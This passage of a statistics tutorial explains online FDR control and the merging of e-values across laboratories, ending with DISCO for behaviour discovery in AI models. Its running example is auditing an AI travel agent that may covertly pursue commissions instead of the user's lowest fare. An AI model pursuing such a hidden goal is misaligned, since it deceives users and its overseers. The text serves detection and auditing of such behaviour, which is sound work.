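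E-SAFFRON is also designed to avoid using up the error budget on tests of false null hypotheses. It deducts from the budget only if the e-value is below 1/λ, and then deducts 1/(1 − λ) times the usual amount. With the suggested λ = 0.1, the cutoff is 10. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true goal is below 10 with probability at least 0.9, so the average deduction for a true goal is still at least the usual amount.

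Unlike e-LOND, these rules require each true goal's e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier decisions. In the proof, the fixed number αγ_i is replaced by a factor that depends on the past, and the expected product of this factor and the e-value can be bounded only if the e-value is valid given that past. Zhang and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most α at any fixed time. Their argument also applies to the SupFDR, since it bounds the FDP by a sum that never decreases.

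As with LORD++, the condition calls for fresh scenes for each goal, and a shared record usually violates it. Suppose the agent pursues commissions, and the investigator tests the lowest-fare goal and then the highest-commission goal on the same choices. A chance run of cheap bookings raises the e-value against the agent's true goal. It also makes the investigator less likely to reject the lowest-fare goal, so e-LORD gives the second test a larger share when the evidence in that test is misleading.

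The same budget rule also controls the FDR with p-values that are valid given earlier decisions. Under that condition, LORD++ guarantees control of only the modified FDR. In a simulation of 500 correlated tests, the p-value versions of the new rules had more power than LORD++, and SAFFRON exceeded its FDR limit by a wide margin.

### Where e-LORD's extra power comes from

Zhang and colleagues report that e-LORD and e-SAFFRON rejected far more false null hypotheses than e-LOND. In a simulated time series with 500 null hypotheses, 40 percent of them false, e-LORD rejected 70.0 percent of the false ones at α = 0.05, e-SAFFRON 70.5 percent and e-LOND 30.9 percent. With 1,000 hypotheses, e-LOND's rate fell to 23.9 percent and the other two stayed near 70 percent.

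These results depend on choosing ω_1 to match the length of the stream. In the figures above, ω_1 is one divided by the number of hypotheses. When ω_1 was one divided by the square root of that number, e-LORD rejected only 22.2 percent of the false null hypotheses in the 500-hypothesis stream, fewer than e-LOND did.

Much of e-LORD's gain over e-LOND probably comes from weights that decline more slowly rather than from reacting to results. At the 500th test, e-LOND's level was 0.025 percent of α, while e-LORD's was still about 10 percent of α. Under the settings in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the upward and downward adjustments to ω_t nearly cancel after a few rejections and a few failures. If ω_t is exactly constant at ω, e-LORD becomes e-LOND with γ_t = ω(1 − ω)^{t−1}. An investigator who expects a long stream can therefore use these weights in e-LOND and keep e-LOND's validity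 under arbitrary dependence.

On a short list, risk aversion can reduce the number of rejections. With the same settings, ω_1 = 1/10 and the ten goals in the favorable order, e-LORD rejects G1 at a threshold of 100 and then halves its share. The threshold for G2 rises to 111, and e-LORD rejects nothing more.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for half-hours with unusual taxi demand in New York at α = 0.1. E-LORD made 47 discoveries, e-SAFFRON 46 and e-LOND 33. About 9 percent of the discoveries by the two newer rules, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, fell outside the periods marked as anomalous, compared with 6 percent for e-LOND.

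### Returning to earlier goals with online e-BH

All the rules so far make a final decision about each goal before the next one arrives. A goal tested early faces a high threshold because there are few rejections yet, and it isn't reconsidered when there are more. The online e-BH procedure of Fischer and colleagues can later reject a goal that it first kept, but it never withdraws a rejection. This suits candidate goals, because keeping a goal on the list doesn't mean concluding that the agent has it.

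After the t-th goal, online e-BH finds the largest k for which at least k of the first t goals satisfy

E_i ≥ 1/(kαγ_i),

and rejects those goals. Adding a goal to the stream leaves the earlier e-values and weights unchanged, so k can only stay the same or grow, unlike when the investigator reruns ordinary e-BH on a growing list.

Suppose the ten goals have equal weights and arrive weakest first. The threshold for rejecting k goals is 100/k. After nine goals, the largest e-values are 64, 40, 31 and 22. Four goals reach 20, but rejection at that threshold requires five, so online e-BH has rejected nothing. When G1 arrives with an e-value of 180, five goals reach 20, and online e-BH rejects G1 to G5 together. E-LOND would reject only G1 at this point. With equal weights, online e-BH always ends with the same rejections as e-BH, whatever the order.

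Online e-BH rejects every goal that e-LOND rejects with the same weights, and it keeps the SupFDR at or below α under arbitrary dependence. In simulations by Fischer and colleagues, its advantage over e-LOND was larger when the evidence against false null hypotheses was weak. When the weights are unequal, the order of the goals still matters. With the steep weights and the weakest goal first, online e-BH rejects nothing, because G1 alone would need an e-value of 1,100.

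An investigator who knows an e-value's distribution under the goal can boost it as for ordinary e-BH, but the gain may be small. In an example with normally distributed data, α = 0.05 and γ_t = 0.01, Fischer and colleagues find a boosting factor of only 1.17. The factor rises to 3.07 if the investigator sets to 0 any e-value too small to be rejected even with ten rejections in total. This makes sense only for a short list of goals, because it gives up rejections that would have been possible with more than ten in total.

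She may also have to commit to her decisions by a certain date, for instance in a report to the developer. A variant called e-TOAD gives each goal a deadline, after which she can no longer drop the goal if she has kept it. It reduces to e-LOND if every deadline is immediate and to online e-BH if there are no deadlines.

### Closed and donation e-LOND

In March 2026 Xu and colleagues published two improvements to e-LOND. Both make at least as many rejections as e-LOND and keep the SupFDR at or below α under arbitrary dependence.

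Closed e-LOND carries closed e-BH over to a stream. For each subset S of the goals so far, the investigator computes a weighted sum of e-values, E_S. The earliest goal in S gets weight γ_1, the next gets γ_2, and so on, whatever their places in the full stream. She may add a goal to her set of rejections R if every subset S then satisfies

E_S ≥ |S ∩ R|/(α|R|).

The gain comes from the weights. E-LOND gives the tenth goal a weight of 1/110 even if the first nine are plainly false. In closed e-LOND, the tenth goal has a weight of 1/2 in the subset that contains only that goal.

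With the steep weights and the strongest goal first, closed e-LOND rejects G1 to G7, while e-LOND rejected three goals. With the weakest goal first, closed e-LOND still rejects nothing. It does not reject even G1, because the subset G10, G9, G8, G7 and G1 has a weighted sum of 6.75, well below the required 10.

Donation e-LOND uses compound e-values to transfer unneeded evidence from earlier goals to the goal under test. If a goal was rejected, the part of its e-value above its own requirement can be donated. If it is still on the list, its whole e-value can be donated. Either donation is capped at 1. If W is the sum of the donations, each multiplied by its goal's weight, the e-LOND threshold is multiplied by 1 − α(R + 1)W. After G1, G2 and G3, W is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.75. The threshold for G4 drops from 50 to 35, which is still above its e-value of 31.

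Xu and colleagues simulated streams of 200 correlated tests at α = 0.1, with 200 trials per setting. Closed e-LOND and donation e-LOND both had more power than e-LOND, and closed e-LOND's lead over donation e-LOND grew with the share of false null hypotheses. On the New York taxi data, donation e-LOND made the most discoveries inside the marked periods, with 16 compared with 10 for closed e-LOND and 8 for e-LOND. The e-values in that test came from estimated densities and have no formal guarantee, so the counts illustrate power but don't show that the methods control errors.

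The time needed for the t-th decision grows like t² for closed e-LOND and like log t for donation e-LOND. On streams of 3,000 hypotheses, closed e-LOND took roughly an hour and donation e-LOND took milliseconds. Either is fast enough for a few dozen goals.

Like closed e-BH, both methods weaken the protection of a single true goal. Closed e-LOND rejected G7 with an e-value of only 6, and donation e-LOND can reject a goal with an e-value of 0. Suppose the stream starts with ten absurd goals, each with an e-value of 1,000. Then W is 10/11, α(R + 1)W is 1, and the threshold for the eleventh goal is 0. Donation e-LOND rejects that goal whatever its e-value, because one false rejection in eleven keeps the FDP below 0.1. Closed e-LOND would require an e-value of at least 1.8.

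A floor of 1/α, here 10, again restores the 10 percent limit for each true goal. The SupFDR guarantee still holds, because both methods allow an investigator to leave a goal on the list. The floor also removes none of e-LOND's rejections, since with the steep weights they all have e-values of at least 20. In the running example, closed e-LOND with this floor rejects G1 to G6.

### Matching the rule to the investigation

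For goals that share transcripts, online e-BH is the natural choice if the investigator can cap the number of goals and leave decisions about them open. If she must decide on each goal immediately, closed e-LOND with a floor makes better use of the evidence than e-LOND. E-LORD and e-SAFFRON are worth considering only for long streams with fresh scenes for each goal.

The table also includes online BH, the p-value counterpart of online e-BH. "Valid given the past" means that the evidence on each true goal stays valid given all earlier decisions.

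| Rule | Input | Assumption about dependence | Guarantee at level α | Can it reject an earlier goal later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | p-values or e-values | none | FWER | no |
| LORD++, SAFFRON | p-values | independent, or positively dependent and valid given the past | FDR at fixed times | no |
| LOND | p-values | independent or positively dependent | FDR at fixed times | no |
| r-LOND | p-values | none | SupFDR | no |
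| e-LOND | e-values | none | SupFDR | no |
| Closed e-LOND, donation e-LOND | e-values | none | SupFDR | no |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | e-values | valid given the past | SupFDR | no |
| Online BH | p-values | independent or positively dependent | FDR at fixed times | yes |
| Online e-BH | e-values | none | SupFDR | yes |

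## Combining e-values from several test batteries and laboratories

Suppose three laboratories test the same candidate goal on the travel agent and get e-values of 12, 8 and 0.5. Their product is 48 and their mean is 6.8. At α = 0.1, the product would rule the goal out but the mean would not, so an investigator combining the results needs to know which she may use.

### The two basic rules

An average is an e-value however the laboratories' results depend on each other, provided she fixes the weights w_1, w_2, … in advance and they add up to 1:

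𝔼[Σ w_l·E_l] = Σ w_l·𝔼[E_l] ≤ Σ w_l = 1

A product is an e-value if each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones:

𝔼[E_1·E_2] = 𝔼[E_1·𝔼[E_2 | E_1]] ≤ 𝔼[E_1] ≤ 1

Repeating the step adds a third laboratory. Vovk and Wang (2020) call e-values with this property "sequential" in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*. Independent e-values always have this property.

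If the investigator chooses the weights after seeing the results, she can put all the weight on the 12. She is then reporting the largest of three e-values, which can have an expected value as high as 3. The product is not valid when laboratories reuse evidence. Suppose six laboratories analyze the same ten scenes for the lowest-fare goal, all with a q that gives the left flight probability 0.8. If the agent takes two right-hand flights, each laboratory gets an e-value of only 1.56, but the product of the six is 14.4. An agent that follows the goal takes at least two right-hand flights in 26 percent of runs, and each time the investigator would wrongly rule out its goal.

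### Why nothing beats the average under arbitrary dependence

If the laboratories worked independently, taking the mean of 12, 8 and 0.5 discards much of the evidence. If the dependence between their e-values is unknown, no valid rule that treats the laboratories alike can give a larger combined e-value than the mean when the mean is above 1, as noted for closed testing. Vovk and Wang (2021) prove this with a short construction in *E-values: Calibration, combination, and applications*.

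Suppose a symmetric rule combines e-values of 12, 8 and 0.5, whose average is 6.83, into 9. Suppose also that the null hypothesis is true, and that the three laboratories get these numbers in random order with probability 1/6.83 and all get 0 otherwise. Each laboratory's e-value is valid because its expected value is 6.83/6.83 = 1. But the rule would produce 9 with probability 1/6.83, so its expected value would be at least 9/6.83, or about 1.32. This exceeds 1, so the rule is not a valid way to combine e-values.

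A merging rule is admissible if no other valid rule always gives at least as large a result and sometimes a larger one. Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging e-values*, extends the theorem to rules that treat laboratories differently, and finds that only weighted averages are admissible. The average may include the constant 1 as a term, which corresponds to betting only part of the stake. Wang's theorem assumes that a larger input never lowers the result. *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (2025) removes that assumption and shows that rules without this property offer effectively no gain.

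The case for the product as the best rule for independent e-values is weaker. Vovk and Wang show that no valid rule gives a larger value than the product when every e-value is at least 1. This result doesn't cover the example, which includes an e-value of 0.5.

### Choosing between the rules

If the laboratories send separate queries to the same fixed model, the investigator can multiply their e-values. This requires fresh contexts, no stored answers and no shared random seeds, the same conditions that applied to separate batteries in the section on stopped e-BH. The product is then the e-value that one investigator would have obtained by running all the scenes herself.

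Multiplying also compounds any error in the goal's rule for acting. In the earlier example, where β was about 1 percent too high and the cautious q was used, the e-value's expected value over 200 scenes was 1.65 instead of 1. The product of three such e-values has an expected value of 4.5, while their average stays at 1.65. An investigator who doubts the rule for acting may therefore prefer the average even when the queries were separate.

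When laboratories analyze the same transcripts, an analyst averages their e-values. If the transcripts only partly overlap, she can do better by splitting each e-value into a factor for the shared scenes and a factor for the laboratory's own scenes. Suppose one laboratory's e-value is 12 = 4 × 3 and another's is 8 = 2 × 4, where the first factor in each product is for the shared scenes. She averages the shared factors and multiplies the result by the other two factors, which gives (4 + 2)/2 × 3 × 4 = 36. The plain product, 96, would count the shared scenes twice, and the plain average is only 10.

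A shared automated grader is harder to handle, because its errors affect every laboratory's e-value and averaging doesn't remove them. Many laboratories use a language model to read an agent's written recommendation and record which flight it chose. If the grader misreads 5 percent of the answers in each direction, an agent that takes the left flight 90 percent of the time appears to take it 86 percent of the time. With q = 0.5, the expected factor for a true lowest-fare goal rises from 1 to 1.18 per scene, and the expected e-value reaches 5.1 over ten scenes. The investigator has to measure the grader's error rates on answers that people have checked and include those rates in the goal's predictions.

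The choice between averaging and multiplying e-values matters when the grader is right on average but its errors vary between versions. Suppose all three laboratories use whichever version of the grader is current, and each e-value has an expected value of 1.5 under one version and 0.5 under another. If the two versions are equally likely, each e-value has an expected value of 1 overall. Their average also has an expected value of 1, so it is still valid, but their product is not, because its expected value is (1.5³ + 0.5³)/2 = 1.75.

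A second laboratory may start work only because the first result looked promising. This would undermine most ways of combining p-values, but the product of the two laboratories' e-values stays valid if the second laboratory uses new queries. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the number of studies can depend on the data and that researchers can design each study after seeing the earlier ones. The second laboratory can use the first one's logs to choose its scenes and its q.

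Averaging e-values needs care because the weights depend on the number of laboratories. Suppose a first e-value is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise under the null hypothesis. An investigator who reports a 10 alone, but averages a 0 with a second laboratory's result, gets an expected value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value. She can avoid this by fixing the number of laboratories in advance and counting each one that hasn't reported as 1. With three planned laboratories and a first result of 12, the running average is (12 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 4.7.

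### Rules between the mean and the product

One very small e-value can greatly reduce the product. If the third laboratory had reported 0.01 instead of 0.5, the product would have dropped from 48 to 0.96. Vovk and Wang describe several rules for combining sequential e-values that give up some of the product's growth to protect against this.

| Rule | 12, 8 and 0.5 | 12, 8 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
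| Mean | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Bet half the wealth on each e-value | 21.9 | 14.8 |
| Average of the products of pairs | 35.3 | 32.1 |
| Product | 48 | 0.96 |

The investigator bets a fraction s of her current total on the next e-value E, which multiplies that total by 1 + s(E − 1). With s = 1/2, the three factors for the first column are 6.5, 4.5 and 0.75. She may choose each s based on the results so far, and can stop betting (s = 0) once her total reaches 1/α. Vovk and Wang prove that no valid rule for combining sequential e-values improves on this kind of betting, and that the mean, the product and the average over pairs are special cases of it.

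Another special case is to divide the e-values into blocks, average within each block and multiply the averages. This suits laboratories that each run several batteries on one set of transcripts. If one laboratory reports e-values of 12 and 8 from the same transcripts and another reports an e-value of 3 from separate queries, the result is 10 × 3 = 30.

Independent e-values allow somewhat more freedom than sequential ones. Vovk and Wang compare them to cards lying face down, which the investigator may turn over in any order, choosing the next card and the next bet from what she has seen. With merely sequential e-values, she must keep to the order in which the laboratories did the work. Either way, she must choose the rule before she sees the numbers. If she can't decide between the mean and the product, she can commit to the average of the two. For e-values of 12, 8 and 0.5, this average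 is 27.4, and it is valid whenever the product is.

### Combining tests that are still running

If each laboratory stops by a rule that uses only its own log, its final number is an e-value and the investigator can average the numbers freely. If a coordinator watches several laboratories and decides for all of them when to stop, the final numbers may not be e-values, because her decision can use information outside the filtration in which each laboratory's e-process is valid.

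Choe and Ramdas show how this affects a test of whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random. One standard e-process for this test uses a summary of the data and is valid only if the decision to stop is based on that summary alone. They ran it on 10,000 random sequences and stopped each time at the first run of five zeros, which can't be detected from the summary. The e-process averaged 1.39 at the stop, above the limit of 1 for a valid e-process, so any average that includes it can also be invalid.

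The remedy is to adjust first and then combine. The coordinator leaves an e-process unchanged if it is valid given everything she knows. For each of the others, she applies an adjuster to the highest value so far. She then averages all the values, adjusted and unchanged, with weights fixed in advance. In the simulation, the average adjusted value when testing stopped was 0.60. Suppose one laboratory's e-process is valid for the coordinator and stands at 12, and another's is valid only locally and has peaked at 8. The adjuster (x − 1 − log x)/(log x)² turns the 8 into 1.14, and with equal weights the average falls from 10 to 6.6.

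Combining e-values loses little evidence when one of the tests gives strong evidence. Choe and Ramdas combined two e-processes to test whether high-volatility days in the S&P 500 stock index occurred at random between 2019 and 2023. One grew in March 2020 and the other in 2022, and the combined e-process grew in both periods. Test batteries that detect different departures from a goal's predictions can complement each other in the same way.

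If the coordinator only wants a decision about one goal, she can skip the adjuster, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of a high peak in each e-process, whatever other information she has. With two laboratories and α = 0.1, she can reject the goal if either peak reaches 20. When the goal should not be rejected, each peak has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, so the total chance of a false rejection is at most 10 percent. To run e-BH on ten goals, she needs the adjuster to turn the peaks into e-values.

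### Merge first, then apply e-BH

With ten goals and three laboratories, the investigator should combine the three e-values for each goal and then run e-BH once on the ten results. The condition for multiplying e-values applies only to the laboratories' e-values for the same goal, since e-BH allows any dependence between goals.

If each laboratory instead runs e-BH first, combining the rejections loses evidence that is too weak for a rejection in any single laboratory. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the example of two laboratories with e-values of 7.3 and 8.7 for the same goal. Neither laboratory could reject the goal at α = 0.1. If they used separate queries, the investigator can multiply the e-values to get 63.5, which is enough for a second rejection in e-BH on ten goals.

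Pooling the rejections also weakens the guarantee. If she rejects every goal that at least one of L laboratories rejected, the pooled list has at least as many rejections as each laboratory's own list. Its false discovery proportion is therefore at most the sum of the laboratories' proportions, and its FDR is at most Lα, or 0.3 for three laboratories with α = 0.1. The FDR can come close to this bound. If every null hypothesis is true and each of the three laboratories independently makes a false rejection with probability 0.1, the pooled list contains a false rejection in 27 percent of investigations.

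Keeping only the goals that every laboratory rejected doesn't control the FDR either. Suppose two laboratories test a long list of goals and each rejects ten, nine correctly. If the nine correct rejections differ and both laboratories make the same mistake, the only goal they both rejected is the one the agent has, so the only rejection kept is false. Requiring agreement does preserve e-BH's per-goal guarantee, while pooling three lists weakens it to 0.3.

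### When laboratories report only their rejections

A laboratory may publish only the goals it ruled out. In *Derandomized knockoffs*, Ren and Barber (2022) faced a similar problem with knockoffs, a method that selects relevant variables by comparing each one with a random imitation. Running it twice on the same data can give different selections. They turned each selection into compound e-values, averaged these over the runs and applied e-BH. Ren notes in ERCIM News that the approach also works for research teams with overlapping samples and extends to any procedure that controls the FDR.

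If a laboratory tests K goals and rejects a set R at false discovery rate (FDR) level α, each goal in R gets the value K/(α|R|) and every other goal gets 0. If V of the rejections are false, the values for the goals whose null hypotheses are true add up to KV/(α|R|). The expected value of this sum is K·FDR/α, which is at most K, as compound e-values require. Averaging each goal's values over laboratories keeps the expected sum at most K, even if the laboratories' results are dependent.

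Suppose that, with K = 10 and α = 0.1, one laboratory rejects G1 to G5 and another rejects G1, G2, G3 and G6. Each of the first laboratory's rejections gets a value of 100/5 = 20, and each of the second's gets 100/4 = 25.

| Goals | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, G2, G3 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |
| G6 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| G4, G5 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| G7 to G10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

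E-BH requires e-values of at least 33.3 to reject three goals, 25 to reject four and 16.7 to reject six, so it rejects none, not even the three that both laboratories rejected. E-values of 20 and 25 are just large enough to reject five and four goals respectively, but the laboratories agree on only three.

Ren and Barber explain why this happens even when the evidence is very strong. Each selection contains the same correct discoveries plus a few false ones that vary from run to run. The discoveries common to all the selections are fewer than those in any one selection, so rejecting them requires larger e-values than any one selection provides. Ren and Barber recommend making each selection at a stricter level than the final level α, and found that α/2 worked well in their simulations. If both laboratories had made the same rejections at level 0.05, the averages would be 45, 25 and 20, and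 e-BH at level 0.1 would reject all six goals. However, the stricter level can lose discoveries, since a laboratory with the e-values of the running example would reject nothing at 0.05.

Ren and Barber repeated their whole analysis 50 times on HIV drug resistance data with 219 mutations. When each repetition used a single run of knockoffs, many mutations were selected in some repetitions but not in others. When each repetition averaged 100 runs, nearly every mutation was selected almost always or almost never. The averaged method made fewer discoveries, but a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that a smaller share of them were false.

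The investigator can sometimes fix the problem in the example above. If a laboratory used e-BH, K/(α|R|) is at most the rejected goal's own e-value, because e-BH rejects a goal only when this holds. The values are then ordinary e-values, and she can apply closed e-BH to their averages. Here it rejects G1, G2, G3 and G6, though the evidence is only just sufficient. If a laboratory used another procedure, she knows only that the values are compound e-values, and Xu and colleagues conjecture that closed e-BH gains nothing over e-BH on those.

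A laboratory that reports only a yes-or-no verdict on a single goal discards even more information. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) treats a yes-or-no test at level α as an e-value that is either 1/α or 0. At α = 0.1, one rejection and one failure to reject therefore average to 5, whether the laboratory that rejected had an e-value of 10 or 180.

### When laboratories report only p-values

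A calibrator turns a p-value into an e-value. Any decreasing, nonnegative function f will do if its average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1 and the investigator fixes it in advance. One family of calibrators is f(p) = κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1/2 this is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10. Averaging the family over all κ gives

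f(p) = (1 − p + p·log p) / (p·(log p)²),

which is 4.5 at p = 0.01 and 20.8 at p = 0.001.

She must not choose κ to maximize the result for the p-value she observed. That maximum, which some software reports as the Vovk–Sellke bound, is 8.0 at p = 0.01. Vovk and Wang warn that it is an overoptimistic upper limit and not an e-value. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is infinite.

Calibrating a p-value into an e-value loses evidence. In the ten-scene test with four right-hand flights, the p-value of 0.013 becomes an e-value of 4.4, while the likelihood ratio from the same choices was 18.4. Calibration also can't correct an invalid p-value, such as one from a laboratory that kept adding scenes until the result looked significant.

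Merging p-values directly doesn't avoid this loss under arbitrary dependence. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) shows that the admissible methods amount to calibrating the p-values and averaging the results. The familiar rule of doubling the average p-value corresponds to the calibrator 2 − 2p.

If one laboratory reports a p-value and another reports an e-value from separate queries, the investigator can divide the p-value by the e-value. The quotient is a valid p-value because the chance that p is at most u·E is at most u times the expected value of E. Ignatiadis and colleagues use e-values this way, as weights for p-values. With p = 0.013 and E = 8, the quotient is 0.0016. Calibrating p and multiplying by 8 would instead give an e-value of 35, whose reciprocal is 0.028. The quotient keeps more of the evidence, but because it is a p-value, it would need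 the BY correction in a list of ten dependent tests.

### Whether the laboratories tested the same null hypothesis

All these rules assume that the laboratories tested the same claim. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* warns that the null hypothesis is rarely identical across studies, and advises researchers to state exactly which claim they are testing and how much variation they will tolerate. Laboratories testing a candidate goal such as "lowest fare" need the same values and the same β, not just the same words for the goal, or each should test the objective at the same several values of β.

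If the laboratories tested different versions of the model, a large product of their e-values shows only that at least one version doesn't follow the goal. The same is true when an agent is retrained during a test. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* gives an example in which the e-value against the claim that television viewing has no association with depression was 0.798 in one study and 126,827 in another. The product is 101,186, although the first study contributed no evidence against the claim. The paper notes that such a result does not establish the association in both studies.

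Suppose the 12, 8 and 0.5 come from three versions of the travel agent. To rule the goal out for every version, the investigator has to reject the claim that at least one version follows it. The smallest e-value is a valid e-value for that claim because it is never more than the e-value of a version that follows the goal. Here it is 0.5, so the goal stays on the list.

An intermediate claim is that at least two of the three versions follow the goal. We can test it with the mean of the two smallest e-values, which is 4.25 here. Statisticians call such claims partial conjunction hypotheses, and *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (2025) develops ways to test many of them together.

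Prompts raise the same problem. If one laboratory tests the agent with the company's instructions about sponsoring airlines and another tests it without them, a combined e-value tests whether the agent follows the goal under both prompts. An agent that looks for the lowest fare until the company mentions commissions would fail this test. An investigator who then struck the lowest fare off her list would miss that the agent still pursues it when commissions aren't mentioned. She should test a separate null hypothesis for each prompt unless she wants to know about behavior that holds across prompts.

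Different candidate lists are easier to reconcile. Suppose one laboratory tested G1 to G10 and another tested G1 to G6 plus four new goals. The combined list has 14 goals, so e-BH's thresholds become 140/k. For a goal that a laboratory never planned to test, the investigator can enter an e-value of 1, since no bet was placed. If the laboratories report only rejections, K in the formula K/(α|R|) is also 14.

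### Selective reporting

An e-value of 1 is the wrong entry for a test that a laboratory ran but didn't report. Suppose a true goal's e-value is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and a laboratory publishes only the 10s. If the investigator enters 1 for each unreported test, the expected value of her entry is 1.9. The product of three such entries has an expected value of 6.9.

Counting an unreported test as 0 is always safe, because no e-value is lower. This makes a product 0, but an average can still be useful. If the laboratory with the e-value of 0.5 had not reported it, the average would have been 20/3 = 6.7 instead of 6.8. The investigator still needs to know that a third laboratory ran the test. If 20 laboratories independently test a true goal and each has a 10 percent chance of getting an e-value of 10, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will get it. A reader who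 sees only that result cannot correct for the other 19.

The same problem arises within a laboratory. If it runs five batteries and reports only the largest e-value, the expected value of the reported e-value can be as high as 5. Reporting the average of the five e-values, or their product if the queries were separate, removes the problem.

*Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026) considers a researcher who runs a series of studies and, in each, chooses both the rejected set and the reported level after seeing the data. By the earlier argument for closed e-BH, the false discovery proportion divided by the reported level has an expected value of at most 1 in every study, and so does its average over all studies. The bound on the average applies only when every study is included, because the average over the studies that someone chose to publish can be much higher.

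### What a laboratory should publish

Other investigators can combine a laboratory's results correctly if it publishes:

- the dated list of candidate goals, with the values and the rule for acting that turn each goal into probabilities, and the rule for q;
- every battery it started, including those it abandoned, and the reason it stopped each one;
- the e-value for every goal on the list, whether or not it rejected the goal;
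- the factor for each scene, with the scene, the agent's choice and the time of the query, so that others can separate shared scenes from new ones or continue the test;
- the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and whether the agent had memory or the server stored answers;
- the grader, its version and its measured error rates;
- any results from other laboratories that it saw before or during its own tests.

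Laboratories should publish their original e-values, because boosted e-values rely on rounding to the thresholds of one particular e-BH analysis and are therefore unsuitable for combining. If an e-process is valid only in the laboratory's own filtration, the laboratory should also publish the highest value the process reached, because a coordinator needs it to apply the adjuster.

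## What happens when these procedures are run on AI models

Google DeepMind researchers have tested e-BH on current AI models. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models investigate other models and report patterns in their behavior. The null hypothesis in these tests is that a pattern is absent, so a rejection adds a finding, and a false rejection means reporting a pattern that doesn't exist. With candidate goals, a rejection instead removes a candidate.

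The experiments covered five tasks. The text-model tasks were to find dishes whose recipes come out longer in one language than another, and topics on which a model answers without hedging. The image-model tasks were to find prompts whose images favor certain cat colors or right-handed people, and half-drawn patterns that a model can or can't mirror accurately. Each run had a budget of 400 to 900 queries.

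Madras and colleagues first tried five methods that use no statistical test. The simplest prompts the target model to describe its own behavior. The most adaptive is an investigator agent that keeps a research log and uses it to plan each round of queries. Averaged over the tasks, their false discovery rates (FDRs) ranged from roughly 0.4 to 1.

Results for single tasks varied more. On one recipe task, a method that searches for edge cases had an FDR of 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the investigator and 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Self-reports were especially unreliable. One led to the claim that an image model mirrors dense patterns correctly less than 90 percent of the time, but the model succeeded 99 times out of 100 in a retest.

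### Adding e-BH as a second stage

To control the errors, Madras and colleagues split each budget in two:

1. The method spends half the queries looking for patterns and proposes at most K̄ of them, a limit fixed in advance.
2. The other half is for new queries, divided equally among the proposed patterns. A statistical test gives each pattern a p-value.
3. A calibrator, κp^(κ−1), turns each p-value into an e-value, and boosted e-BH runs with the thresholds for K̄ hypotheses.

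The new queries serve the same purpose as fresh scenes do when an investigator proposes a goal after seeing behavior. At α = 0.1, every method's average FDR fell to 0.02 or less on the text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks. True discoveries fell by 36 percent on average, partly because each method could use only half the queries for its search.

FDR control was worst on the handedness task, where four of the five methods still had estimated FDRs of 0.17 to 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were not valid, testable statements. The methods can propose any hypothesis that can be stated in words, but the e-BH guarantee applies only to the claim tested statistically. If the reported claim is broader, it can be false even though the rejection was correct.

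### Counting the hypotheses afterward

Fixing K̄ in advance reduces power when the search tests fewer than K̄ patterns. If K̄ is 30 and the search tests only ten, every threshold is three times as high as it would be for a list of ten. But an investigator can't just replace K̄ in e-BH with the number of patterns she tested, because that number may depend on the evidence.

Suppose every null hypothesis is true, and the k-th e-value is 10k with probability 1/(10k) and 0 otherwise. Each e-value then has an expected value of 1. The investigator tests up to ten hypotheses and stops at the first positive e-value. If that is the k-th, she runs e-BH at α = 0.1 as if she had planned exactly k tests. The threshold for one rejection is then 10k, which equals the e-value, so she rejects that hypothesis. She makes a false rejection in 26 percent of investigations, compared with less than 1 percent if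 she uses the thresholds for ten hypotheses.

Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, makes it safe to count afterward by limiting what the investigating agent sees and how long it can pursue a pattern:

1. The agent chooses a pattern to test, either a new one or an earlier one that is not frozen. It sees the wording of earlier patterns, their past queries and a coarse label for the evidence on each, such as "moderate". It doesn't see the target model's outputs or the exact e-values.
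2. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of queries for the target model.
3. A statistical test, chosen before the first batch for that pattern, gives a p-value.
4. The pattern's running e-value is multiplied by κp^(κ−1). The pattern is frozen if this product reaches a limit e_max, or after n_max batches.
5. When the budget runs out, e-BH runs with K_obs, the number of patterns tested, at an adjusted level α*.

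In the experiments on AI models, e_max was 50 and n_max was 3, and the agent abandoned any pattern whose e-value fell below 0.99.

Freezing and coarse labels are two of DISCO's four assumptions. The other two are that the distribution of the p-values under a true null hypothesis is known, and that each response depends on the past only through the current query. The stopped e-BH procedure also needs this last condition for separate batteries. Under these four assumptions, once the labels for a true null hypothesis are known, its exact e-value adds no information about K_obs. The e-BH proof can then take the expected value of each e-value separately, as it does for a fixed list.

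### DISCO's two bounds

Before a run, DISCO guarantees that

FDR ≤ α·E_A + K̄·P_H.

Here P_H is the probability that the e-value for a true null hypothesis reaches e_max within n_max batches. E_A is the expected value of such an e-value if it has stayed below e_max, maximized over the possible numbers of batches. The first term covers runs in which no true null hypothesis reaches e_max. The second term covers all other runs, where every rejection is counted as false.

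The bound depends heavily on the settings. With α = 0.05, K̄ = 30, κ = 0.5, e_max = 200 and n_max = 3, P_H is 0.00006 and E_A is about 1, so the bound is 0.052. With κ = 0.2 and e_max = 50, P_H rises to 0.0026 and E_A falls to 0.75, which gives a bound of 0.12. If the investigator knew only that the p-values were valid, Ville's inequality would limit P_H to 1/e_max, and the first bound would rise from 0.052 to 0.20.

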